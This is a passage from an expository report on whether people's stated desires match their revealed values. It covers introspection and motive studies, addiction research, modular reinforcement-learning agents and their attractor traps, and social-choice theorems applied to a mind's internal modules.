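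Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, designed a test that avoids many of these problems. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers then estimated the weights that best explained the choices. In the simplest case, the value of a home is *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₉*x*₉, where each *x* is the home's score on one attribute and each *w* is its weight, and the person takes the home with the higher value. The researchers also fitted models of shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. Only 40% of participants used the full calculation, though earlier studies had assumed that everybody did.

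In this report's terms, the fitted weights give a person's revealed value and the reported weights give her own account of it. Within individuals, the two correlated at 0.80 on average in one study of home choices and 0.86 in another. The correlation was 0.57 in a study with real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at reporting which shortcuts they used. Between 35% and 47% got the whole method right, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

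The test also meets Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy in working out the weights. The people who made the choices did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so they evidently knew something that their choices did not show. Yet their accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves good at introspection were no more accurate than others.

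Before learning the results, 147 decision scientists predicted a lower average correlation for the homes (0.44), and the senior faculty among them predicted 0.32. The task may explain part of the difference. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and everything that could influence a choice was labeled on the screen. Shoppers judging stockings had no label for position and no reason to think about it. People may therefore know well how much they care about the factors they are considering, yet miss influences that haven't occurred to them.

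Researchers could test Alexander's idea in the same way, by making a job's prestige one of the nine attributes. But if people under-reported how much prestige influenced their choices, they might be deceiving themselves, or they might know the truth and be deceiving only the researchers.

### Two measures of the same motive

A person might know her reasons for a choice she makes in seconds, such as choosing a home, without knowing what drives her over years. Since the 1950s, David McClelland and others have measured these longer-lasting motives without asking people about them. Participants write stories about ambiguous pictures, and trained coders count certain themes. For the need to achieve, these include competing against a standard of excellence, accomplishing something unique and pursuing an achievement over a long time. Motives measured this way are called implicit, and motives that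 people claim on questionnaires are called explicit or self-attributed.

Implicit measures of motives, which use stories, barely agree with explicit ones, which use questionnaires. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with 6,151 people, most of them students. After correcting for measurement error, they found an average correlation of 0.13, so each measure accounts for 1.7% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation (the need for close, friendly relationships) and 0.04 for power, which was indistinguishable from zero. These figures are too imprecise to establish a real difference between the motives, though people may deny wanting power because it sounds bad. Samples of older people showed no better agreement than samples of younger people.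 More recent studies found weaker agreement than early ones, perhaps because early researchers hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires and tended to publish results that supported this.

Two measures can also fail to correlate because one of them is mostly noise, and some psychologists have doubted that the stories measure anything reliably. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected the story scores for disagreement between coders, who agreed well (0.86 on average). But agreement between coders doesn't show that the writer would have written a similar story the next day. Suppose that the stories' reliability, counting this day-to-day variation, is only 0.3. The questionnaires' average reliability is 0.75, so dividing the uncorrected correlation of 0.095 by √(0.3 × 0.75) gives about 0.20, which is still weak. Thrash and Elliot (2002) nonetheless questioned whether the two kinds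 of motive are fully independent, and the difference in format between stories and rating scales could also hide some agreement.

The best reason to think both measures capture something is that they predict different behaviour. McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in 1989 that implicit motives drive what people do spontaneously, because the activity itself is rewarding, while explicit motives guide deliberate responses to what other people expect. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2005), in *An implicit motive perspective on competence*, instead expect implicit motives to affect aspects of performance such as speed and effort, and explicit motives to affect judgements and decisions.

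In an experiment by Brunstein and Hoyer, 88 students took an implicit measure of achievement motivation and a questionnaire about it, then worked on a concentration task. The researchers gave them feedback, fixed in advance, on whether they were improving or getting worse compared with their own earlier results and with other people. Students with high implicit scores responded faster after being told they had fallen behind their own past performance. Questionnaire scores had no such effect on speed. Later, the students could continue with the task or switch to something unrelated to achievement. Among those told they were falling behind other people, students who described themselves as achievement-motivated were more likely to continue (a correlation of 0.46). Implicit scores did not predict who continued.

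If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, a questionnaire could predict that the schoolteacher will sign up for a writing course but be a poor guide to how hard she'll work alone on chapter six. Her claim to be ambitious would not be false, since it would predict some of her decisions. But one experiment with 88 students is limited evidence, and the meta-analysis examined only how closely the measures agree, not how well each predicts behaviour.

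### Wanting something without liking it

Drug addiction shows that people can have a strong urge to do something they neither enjoy nor approve of. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call this urge "wanting", in quotation marks, or incentive salience. It draws people's attention to a cue, such as the sight of a bottle, and pulls them toward it. They distinguish it from liking, the pleasure of consuming the thing, and from wanting in the everyday sense, which they call cognitive desire. A cognitive desire has a goal that a person can state. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* includes a passage in which they write that "wanting" need not have a conscious goal.

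The three also depend on different parts of the brain. "Wanting" relies mainly on dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain cells release into forebrain areas such as the nucleus accumbens. Liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine. For example, rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, and Berridge and Robinson found that they still did so after losing nearly all the dopamine in these forebrain areas. Such rats will not seek out food, however, and starve unless someone feeds them.

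*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes the strength of an urge as depending on how closely a person has learned to associate the cue with reward and on the current state of her dopamine system. A simplified version multiplies the two. Suppose a man's learned association between a bottle and reward has a strength of 4, his dopamine system has a sensitivity of 1, and his desire to stay sober has a strength of 8. The urge is 4 × 1 = 4, so an arbiter that follows the strongest demand keeps him sober. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive for a long time. If the man's sensitivity rises to 3, the same bottle produces an urge of 12 and he drinks, although he enjoys the drink no more than before and his desire to stay sober is still 8. When no bottle or other cue is in sight, he has no urge to drink.

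This bears on Caplan's claim that such a man may simply prefer drink. The drinker's choices do reveal a ranking, but on Berridge and Robinson's account the ranking reflects how strongly cues make him want to drink, which may have little to do with how much he enjoys drinking or what he thinks best. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes addiction as the clearest case of this separation, in which "wanting" stays intense long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even though the person recognises the harm. The drinker can therefore be both sincere and correct when he says he wants to stop.

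The separation between "wanting" and liking is well supported in animals, but the theory's account of human addiction is more contested. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) defend it against rival theories that attribute addiction to habit, relief of withdrawal or weakened prefrontal control, though these explanations can be true together. They also defend it against critics who doubt that craving matters much or that addiction is ever compulsive. Because the theory was built on drugs that alter the dopamine system, applying it to a tired teacher watching a television series requires separate evidence.

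### Intentions that people do not carry out

For everyday goals, the most direct evidence comes from studies that ask people what they intend to do and later check what they did. Paschal Sheeran (2002) combined the results of 422 such studies and found a correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, which means intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in what people did. Among people who intended to do something, such as exercise or attend a medical screening, about 47% did not do it, whereas only about 7% of those who did not intend to do it did it anyway.

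A correlation between intentions and behaviour cannot show that the intentions caused the behaviour, since people who already exercise will also say that they intend to. Thomas Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore collected 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, the treated group's intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with the control group, and their behaviour changed by 0.36. This is good evidence that reported goals affect behaviour, but that behaviour changes much less than the goals do. It isn't quite conclusive, because a programme that strengthens an intention may also teach skills or remove obstacles.

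People sometimes fail to do what they want because they forget, miss the moment to begin, or find that the gym is shut, rather than because they wanted something else more. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of plans of the form "if it is seven o'clock and I have cleared the table, then I will sit down at my desk". Such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average. A plan like this gives the teacher no new reason to write, so if it gets her to her desk, her desire was strong enough to move her once something prompted it at the right time. That is evidence against the idea that her ambition was only a pose.

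### Where a desire comes from and whether it lasts

A record of unfulfilled intentions doesn't show where the intentions came from. The closest experimental evidence that an unconscious process can set a goal comes from priming, in which people see words related to a goal without realising that the words are meant to influence them. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people who had found words such as "win" and "achieve" in a puzzle did better on later puzzles. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) tried twice to reproduce this effect and failed both times. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) pooled 352 results on priming with words and found a modest average effect on behaviour, about a third of a standard deviation, which was larger when people valued the goal. That average may be too high if failed experiments went unpublished, and even a real effect would show only that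 a word can briefly activate a goal a person already has, whereas Dai's hidden part has to create new goals and keep them in place for years.

Research on motives offers little support for such a hidden part. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* reanalysed three studies with 309 people in the United States and Germany. Their personal goals matched the explicit motives they reported on questionnaires, but generally had little or no connection with their implicit motives. If an implicit need for power set people's goals, we might expect people with that need to have more power-related goals. Dai could answer that the hidden part gives a power-seeker a disguised goal, but then these data can't support his model. McClelland and his colleagues proposed more simply that people take their explicit motives from what their family, friends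 and society value, and partly from watching their own behaviour.

There is better evidence that some preferences are unstable. In choice-blindness experiments, people who accept a face they did not choose as their own choice can come to prefer it, and researchers have used similar tricks to shift political attitudes and to reverse moral opinions moments after people announced them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, in which students wrote essays against their own views and moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students correctly reported their current opinion but believed they had always held it. However, most of these experiments involved opinions that people had only just formed or had little invested in. Morris and colleagues could also describe most people's 100 choices with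 a single set of weights for each person, close to the set that person reported.

The best-supported explanation for the teacher is that she really does want to write, but tiredness, the screen or the lack of a prompt at the right moment usually keeps her from doing it. Her report could be false, but the strongest evidence of false reports concerns people's reasons for particular choices, and few of those studies test whether someone is wrong about a goal she has held for years. An unstable value is more likely if her interest in the book is new than if she has collected the town's records since her twenties. The idea that a concern for standing produced her wish to write still rests almost entirely on interpretation, because none of these experiments followed a person's goals while the rewards for them changed.

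## How an arbiter turns many goals into one action

The schoolteacher can do only one thing at eight o'clock, however many goals her modules have. Engineers who build modular agents face the same problem and have to write the arbiter themselves. Because they also choose each module's goal, they can compare the parts with the whole far more exactly than a psychologist can.

### Adding up forecasts

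Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action *a*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Rewards count for less the later they come. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.9² = 0.81 if it arrives two steps later.

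In a modular agent, each module has its own reward. Module *j* learns a forecast, *Q*ⱼ(*s*, *a*), of all the discounted reward it will collect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had the modules pass these numbers to an arbiter, which adds them up for each action and takes the action with the largest sum:

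*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*)

Such an agent aims at a pooled value in which every goal has equal weight. A designer who cares more about one goal can multiply that module's forecasts by a larger number.

Russell and Zimdars preferred this to designs in which each module only recommends an action. The teacher's four evenings show one reason. None of her modules would recommend an hour of writing followed by the series, although that evening has the highest sum. An arbiter can find this compromise only if it has information about how much each module would lose by it.

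### An agent that never leaves

A forecast of future reward depends on what the agent will do later. A module can calculate its forecast as if it will control every later action, or it can learn from what the whole agent does.

Suppose an agent has two modules and three actions. Going left or right ends the episode, with a reward of 1 for module 1 if the agent goes left and for module 2 if it goes right. Staying gives no reward and returns the agent to the start. The discount factor is 0.9.

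If each module's forecast assumes that the module will be in control, staying has a value of 0.9 for both, because module 1 would go left on the next turn and module 2 would go right. The table compares these selfish forecasts with ones that account for the agent always going left when it leaves the start.

| Action | Module 1, selfish | Module 2, selfish | Sum | Module 1, actual policy | Module 2, actual policy | Sum |
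|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

With selfish forecasts, staying scores 1.8, so the arbiter picks it. Staying changes nothing, so the arbiter picks it again every turn, and neither module ever earns anything.

Staying where it is ranks first in this agent's revealed value, so someone who watched the agent would conclude that it likes staying. But neither module ranks staying first, and staying forever has a pooled value of zero. Two bad forecasts are therefore enough to make a whole agent pursue something that none of its parts pursues, without any hidden part or weakness of will.

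Experience does not correct these forecasts. Under Q-learning, a common learning rule, a module's forecast for an action is the reward it receives plus 0.9 times its own best forecast in the next state. Module 1's best forecast is always 1, for going left, so its forecast for staying is still 0.9 after a thousand wasted turns.

Another rule, Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action), uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the module's best next action. If new forecasts fully replace old ones, each update multiplies a module's forecast for staying by 0.9 as long as the agent keeps staying. The sum falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then to 1.46, and after six updates it is 0.96. Leaving now scores higher, so the agent leaves. If it settles on going left, module 1's forecast for staying rises back to 0.9, since the agent will go left next, but module 2's falls to 0. The sum is still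 below 1, so the agent does not go back to staying.

Russell and Zimdars found that modules learning by Sarsa produce the best policy for the whole agent, while modules learning by Q-learning on their own do not. Each Sarsa module predicts its share of the reward from the actions the agent will actually take, so the predictions add up to the reward the whole agent will get. Each Q-learning module predicts its reward as if it alone will choose the agent's later actions, so the modules' predictions are for different futures, at most one of which can happen.

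The repair increases the sum but doesn't necessarily benefit every module. If the agent always goes left, module 2 gets nothing, and the arbiter has no reason to alternate because going right scores no higher. An arbiter that followed the strongest single demand would also have avoided the trap. Even with selfish forecasts, it would leave at once, because going left is worth 1 to module 1 and staying is worth only 0.9 to any module. But it would never choose the teacher's split evening.

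### Attractors

The trap can occur even when the two rewards differ. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the case where going left gives a reward of *r*₁ and going right gives *r*₂. With selfish forecasts, staying scores γ(*r*₁ + *r*₂), where γ is the discount factor, and the agent is stuck if this is more than the larger reward. Suppose the rewards are 5 on the left and 1 on the right. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying scores 5.4, so the agent waits for both rewards instead of taking the 5. At that discount factor, the agent takes a reward only if it is more than nine times the other.

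This problem differs from the puzzle of Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it is exactly as hungry as it is thirsty. A coin toss or an extra carrot could save the donkey. Laroche and colleagues point out that breaking ties at random does not help here, because selfish forecasts make the agent strictly prefer waiting.

They call a state an attractor if

max over *a* of Σ *w*ⱼ*Q*ⱼ(*s*, *a*) < γ Σ *w*ⱼ max over *a* of *Q*ⱼ(*s*, *a*)

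where the *Q*s are selfish forecasts and the *w*s are weights. On the left is the highest total the agent can get from one action now. On the right is the total the modules expect if the agent loses a turn and then each of them gets its own way. An agent in an attractor need not stand still. It may wander among several such states and never finish anything.

In one of their examples, the agent has a wall to the south and three fruits, each a few steps away in a different direction. A step towards any fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At a discount factor of 0.9, walking into the wall scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 and a step towards a fruit scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

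Laroche and colleagues found the same behaviour in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. Pac-Boy moves through a maze with 75 possible fruit locations and two ghosts that wander at random. Eating a fruit adds 1 to the score, and touching a ghost subtracts 10. The researchers assigned a module to each possible fruit. With selfish forecasts and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there, moving only to dodge a ghost.

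Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made the selfish modules play almost perfectly, because each fruit then mattered only when it was close. But at 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth about a ten-thousandth of its full value, so a little random noise in the rewards is enough to hide it. Sarsa modules, which predict the arbiter's choices, played almost as well as these short-sighted modules without noise. They played better with noise, even when the noise in their rewards had a hundred times the variance.

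A module can also assume that later actions will be random. In the example with two modules, staying would then be worth 0.43 to each, or 0.86 in total, so the agent would leave. But this assumption makes a module too cautious near danger. For example, it would keep the agent off a bridge because an agent walking at random would fall off.

Laroche and colleagues proved that having each module predict the arbiter's choices leads to the best policy for the whole agent if every module sees the complete state. A module that sees only part of the state can't always predict the arbiter's choice, because that choice may depend on something the module can't see. In Pac-Boy, the agent learned to play nearly perfectly even though its modules saw only part of the state, but no theorem guarantees that result.

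### Why anyone would build an agent this way

Modules are useful largely because each one takes in only part of the game's state. Pac-Boy, the fruits and the ghosts can be arranged in about 10²⁸ ways. A module for one fruit needs as input only Pac-Boy's position, which has 76 possibilities, and whether that fruit is still there, making 152 cases in total.

Selfish sums can be worth using even though they are wrong. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 positions from a small fruit-collecting game. A perfect player using the correct values would do much better than one using the selfish sums. But the networks learned the selfish sums more easily, and more easily still when they learned each module's number separately. An agent with little experience to learn from may do better with a good estimate of a slightly wrong quantity than with a bad estimate of the right one.

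Animals also have to satisfy many needs with one body. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables at healthy levels. Some were single learners, and others had a separate subagent for each need. The modular agents explored more without any added incentive, coped better when the environment changed, and had less trouble as the number of needs grew. One plausible reason for the extra exploration is that a trip to find water also takes a hungry agent past places where it would not have looked for food. These were simulations, and a better single learner might close the gap, but the comparison shows that separate goals can serve the whole agent well even when they conflict.

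Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, compared decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under physiological limits, the best one can contain agents in conflict with each other. They point out that conflict can therefore emerge even if natural selection acts only on the whole animal. Internal conflict would be a defect in a brain with unlimited machinery, which could simply choose the best action. Their result does not establish whether human brains are an example of an optimal structure with conflicting agents.

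Livnat and Pippenger's result means that parts with a common purpose can also conflict. This weakens an inference that Dai's model invites, that if someone's parts conflict, each part evolved to serve an interest of its own.

Giving a part its own goal can also make that part easier to train. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, review systems that control simulated bodies. A controller for the legs learns slowly if its only feedback is whether the body eventually reached the kitchen, and faster if it gets a score at every step for moving like a walking human. Designers may also let a low-level controller run without instructions from above, so that the whole system fails less easily. Many animals keep much of their behaviour after losing large parts of the nervous system, which suggests that their lower controllers also work partly on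 their own.

All these designs assume that modules report their forecasts honestly. A module that exaggerated would have more influence on the sum. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides limited energy among brain systems, each of which alone has the information about how much it needs. The coordinator's best policy is to cap what each system receives and lower that cap when the other systems ask for more. This is an economic model and doesn't show that brain systems exaggerate. But anyone who designs an arbiter has to decide whether to trust its inputs, including in AI agents made of several language models.

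Separate forecasts also let a designer adjust an agent's behaviour. *Strategy Masking* (2025), for example, describes splitting the agent's reward into parts so that a developer can do this during or after training. But Sarsa forecasts describe what happens under the arbiter used in training, so if a developer later sets one module's weight to zero, the remaining forecasts may be wrong until the modules have been trained under the new policy.

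A system can have several modules but only one goal. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses agents that keep several value functions so that they can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. When modules give rival estimates of the same reward, the arbiter decides which estimate to rely on. The teacher's arbiter has a harder job because it must choose among different goals.

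### People walking among targets and obstacles

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested whether a summing arbiter can describe what people do. Twenty-five students wearing virtual-reality headsets walked across a room along a winding path, among 12 targets and 12 obstacles. Depending on the instructions, they had to follow the path only, follow it and avoid obstacles, follow it and collect targets, or do all three. Each student walked four times under each instruction, with a new arrangement every time.

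The model has separate modules for the path, targets and obstacles. Each module has its own reward *r*, which is negative for obstacles, and its own discount factor γ. An object at distance *d* adds *r*γ^*d* to the value of a step, and the arbiter sums these amounts over all objects. With values close to the averages the researchers found, a target two steps away adds 0.18 × 0.77² ≈ 0.11 and an obstacle one step away subtracts 0.42 × 0.68 ≈ 0.29, so the walker would give up that target to avoid that obstacle.

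Zhang and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to find the rewards and discount factors that made each student's steps most likely. They estimated these values from three walks and then predicted the direction of each step in the fourth. The table gives the average error in degrees, where random guessing would give 90.

| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
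|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, all values fitted | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Modular, same size of reward for each relevant goal | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Modular, discount factor fixed at 0.99 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Single learner without modules | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |

The modular models did far better than the single learner, but the comparison favored them because a walk supplied only about 100 data points, too few for a learner that has to consider every combination of objects at once. The result is good evidence that researchers can model walkers more efficiently with modules, but weaker evidence that walkers' brains contain them. Fitting each student's rewards separately improved accuracy by no more than three degrees, and made no clear difference in two of the four conditions.

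A better argument for modules is that the fitted values carried over from one task to another. Zhang and colleagues took the obstacle reward from the obstacle-avoidance walks and the target reward from the target-collection walks, and used them to predict the rewards in the walks that combined both tasks. They predicted 0.415 for obstacles and found 0.422, and predicted 0.177 for targets and found 0.180. We would have less reason to expect such close agreement if people had worked out a fresh plan for each task. However, these figures are averages over all 25 students, and values for goals that the instructions left out did not carry over.

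The formula *r*γ^*d* assumes that the walker will head straight for the object, which is the same selfish assumption that traps Pac-Boy. This experiment was unlikely to reveal attractors in people, because objects vanished on contact, so nobody had a reason to linger at one, and the path attracted walkers even from far away. The researchers chose the three modules themselves and did not test other arbiters. They mention one that attends to different modules at different times, and say that nobody knows whether it would describe people better.

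The instructions changed the rewards. Obstacles mattered more to students who had agreed to avoid them, and targets mattered more to students who had agreed to collect them. So a goal that a person has consciously accepted can change how heavily her modules count. The accepted goal did not have complete control, because students still stepped around obstacles that their instructions did not mention. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the students how much each goal mattered to them, so they could not make the comparison between reported and fitted weights that Morris and colleagues made for people choosing homes.

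### Several agents, or one that changes its goal

Scientists and writers disagree about whether brains contain anything like these competing modules. In *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, an essay for the website Edge, the neuroscientist David Eagleman compares the brain to a representative democracy. Parties with overlapping ways of solving the same problem compete for control, which is why people can argue with themselves.

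Byrnes thinks the brain has to use a single valuation to choose what to do. Someone deciding between the couch and the gym will end up in one place, so her brain has to weigh everything together somehow, and he knows of no convincing alternative to a single reward signal. He suspects that even a bacterium combines food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how well it is doing, though he calls this speculation. He accepts that the brain also makes separate predictions, such as whether a plan will lead to food, but he thinks it may be misleading to call each of these a small value system.

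A single signal can still produce an agent that divides its time. Byrnes's example is a reward equal to log(eating) + log(social status). Suppose the agent has ten hours, and the amounts of food and status it gets equal the hours it spends on each. A second hour of eating adds 0.69 to the reward, but a ninth adds only 0.12, so the agent does best by spending five hours on each. Someone who goes back and forth between two goals may therefore have only one valuation.

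His argument does show that a mind needs some way to reach a decision, but it is less clear that this has to be a single sum. Laroche and colleagues list voting among the ways to combine modules, and a vote can use the modules' rankings without putting their rewards on a common scale. Voting has its own problems, including the limits that impossibility theorems place on combining preferences.

A 2026 online discussion of managed and unmanaged agency took up the same dispute. It began with an agent that wants caffeine and starts a subprocess to fetch coffee, but settles for tea because the coffee machine is broken. A managed subprocess then stops, whereas an unmanaged one would keep pushing for a trip to the coffee shop. The proposer thought that minds must have developed ways to control their subprocesses.

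Several participants doubted that people have such subagents. One, who had spent years in computational cognitive neuroscience, argued that planning needs the global workspace, which can plan for only one goal at a time, so a person is one agent that switches between goals. He thought that goals do compete in parallel, but through learned associations rather than plans. For example, a man who has often felt bad after arguing online may close the website before he has decided whether to comment. He has learned that closing the page brings relief, even if it looks as though a subagent planned to keep him out of trouble.

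Others thought this underrated what goes on in the background. One described going to bed as a vote in which tiredness and the wish for tomorrow to go well favour sleep, while the wish to put tomorrow off favours staying up. Another cited self-deception as evidence that subgoals scheme against each other. In one example from the discussion, a man trying to save money noticed that he wanted to buy a pizza quickly, before he could think about the price.

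The pizza example fits either account. A subagent might have planned to keep the price out of mind, or the man might have learned that hesitation usually ends with no pizza. A trick would favour the subagent account if it took several steps and the man had never had a chance to learn it. None of the participants described such a trick, and most of their evidence came from introspection.

The two sides also disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Both accept that the brain evaluates many things in parallel. If every module forecasts what the whole agent will actually do, the sum of their forecasts equals the forecast of a single learner with the combined reward. Nobody could then tell the two designs apart by watching what the agent chooses.

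Selfish forecasts, in which each module expects to get its way later, would visibly affect behavior. Suppose someone is hesitating between two equally good jobs when one employer offers a bit more money. A person with a single valuation should then decide quickly, but one whose modules make selfish forecasts might keep waiting through several raises, as the agent in the example does until one reward is nine times the other. Nobody seems to have run this test on people, and it would have to rule out ordinary reasons for waiting, such as the hope of a third offer.

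### What a conscious desire would be on each view

If modules work in parallel, a conscious desire competes with goals that the person may be unable to report. The teacher can be right that she wants to write and still have little idea what she will do, because her report covers only one of the competing goals and not how much weight each one gets. At eight o'clock she still wants to write, but other goals outweigh that desire.

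If one system pursues goals in turn, a conscious desire is the goal that currently occupies the workspace. When she talks about the book at lunch, writing is her goal and she reports it correctly. By evening, a different goal has replaced it because tiredness has changed what her brain predicts will be rewarding, just as someone who is full but thirsty expects little reward from food. She and the observer are mistaken only if they assume her lunchtime report also describes the evening. This view also leaves little room for Dai's hidden part, since a process outside the workspace could not plan a career for her. Status might still shape her interests, but through associations, as the critics of his model suggested.

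The two views imply different remedies. A teacher whose desire loses a vote needs something that changes the votes, such as a nap before dinner, while one whose goal has dropped out of the workspace may need only a reminder. The success of if-then plans suggests that reminders often help, but this doesn't settle which view is right, because a reminder could also strengthen one module's demand.

At ten past eight, with the series already playing, a friend could ask her what she would most like to be doing. If a module for writing had just lost the vote, she might say she would rather be writing, whereas if a single system had changed its goal, she should say she wants to watch. But the question would itself remind her of the book, so it would be better to ask what was on her mind.

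## When a collection of modules has one set of values

Comparing what the schoolteacher consciously wants with what she values overall assumes that she has overall values. Whether she does depends on her arbiter. With different arbiters, the same three modules can give her one consistent ranking of evenings, make her switch between options in a cycle, or keep her doing whatever she is already doing.

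### Three modules that vote

The teacher's modules, which track her manuscript, her rest and her standing with other people, rank her four possible evenings as follows.

| Module | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | Write all evening | Write, then watch | Writers' group | Watch all evening |
| Rest | Watch all evening | Write, then watch | Writers' group | Write all evening |
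| Standing | Writers' group | Write all evening | Write, then watch | Watch all evening |

Suppose her arbiter compares evenings two at a time and lets the majority of modules decide. Writing all evening beats the split evening, because the manuscript and standing modules rank it higher. The split evening beats the writers' group with the votes of manuscript and rest, but the writers' group beats writing all evening with the votes of rest and standing. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. No utility function fits them, because it would need *u*(write) > *u*(split) > *u*(group) > *u*(write).

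Her choice then depends on the order in which she compares the options, because the one she considers last wins. For example, if she compares writing with the split evening and then compares the winner with the writers' group, she goes to the group. If she keeps reconsidering, and each change of plan takes five minutes, she can lose the whole evening to changes that a majority of her modules approved.

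Watching television loses to each of the other three options by two votes to one. So a teacher who watches it nearly every night is not deciding by majority vote, at least not with these rankings.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have such problems too. If there are at least three options and the members may rank them in any way, no rule can turn their rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three conditions: it follows every unanimous preference, compares two options only by how the members rank those two, and gives no single member complete control. An arbiter can escape this result by using more than rankings, such as how strongly each module prefers one evening to another.

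### When the whole is a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 when such strengths must combine into a weighted sum. His theorem concerns a society and its members, but the mathematics is the same for an agent and its modules. It deals with gambles, such as a party that will be quiet with probability 0.9, and it has three conditions:

1. Each module ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of its scores weighted by their probabilities.
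2. The whole agent also ranks gambles by an expected utility.
3. If every module is indifferent between two gambles, so is the whole agent.

The modules and the whole must also agree on the probabilities. The whole agent's utility is then

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + a constant

If the whole agent also prefers every gamble that some module prefers and no module opposes, the weights can all be positive.

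We can see why the theorem holds by describing each gamble with a list of its expected scores, one for each module. By the third condition, two gambles with the same list are equally good for the whole agent, so a gamble's value to the agent depends only on its list. By the first two conditions, a coin toss between two gambles has a list and a value that are the averages of theirs, and other odds give averages weighted by those odds. The agent's value must therefore be a weighted sum of the expected scores plus a constant, because no other function of the list preserves these averages for every possible mixture.

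When the conditions hold, pooled value with these weights gives the same ranking as revealed value. An observer can then estimate the weights from choices, much as Morris and colleagues did for the attributes of homes. But the theorem does not put the modules' scores on a common scale, because doubling one module's scores and halving its weight leaves pooled value unchanged.

A mind could break any of the conditions. An arbiter that follows the strongest demand breaks the second. Writing scores 10 with the manuscript module and watching scores 10 with the rest module, so this arbiter rates the two evenings equally. A coin toss between them gives each of those modules an expected score of only 5, so the arbiter rates the coin toss below either evening. An agent that ranks gambles by expected utility would rate all three equally. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that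 a fair society might instead prefer the coin toss, because it gives both sides a chance. An arbiter that was fair in this way would also break the second condition.

Modules may also disagree about probabilities, since each has its own inputs. Suppose a party gives the rest module 1 if it is quiet and −1 if it is lively, and gives the standing module the reverse. Staying at home gives both 0. If the rest module assigns a 90% probability to a quiet party and the standing module assigns 90% to a lively one, going has an expected value of 0.8 for each, so both favour it. But at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. An arbiter that used a single probability estimate and weighted the modules equally would have no reason to go, because their expected values would cancel whatever the estimate. The selfish modules that trapped an agent at its starting point had a similar disagreement, because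 each expected to control the next move.

The first condition fails for a module that does not rank gambles. A habit may respond to a cue with a certain strength but have nothing corresponding to a preference between a sure hour of television and a 50% chance of two hours. A weighted sum can still be a good approximation, as it was for many of the people choosing between homes, but that evidence comes from one kind of decision made in one session.

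### A committee in which every member has a veto

Theorists often justify utility functions by arguing that an agent without one will waste resources, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. In 2019 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued that this leaves out agents with incomplete preferences, meaning they have no preference either way between some options.

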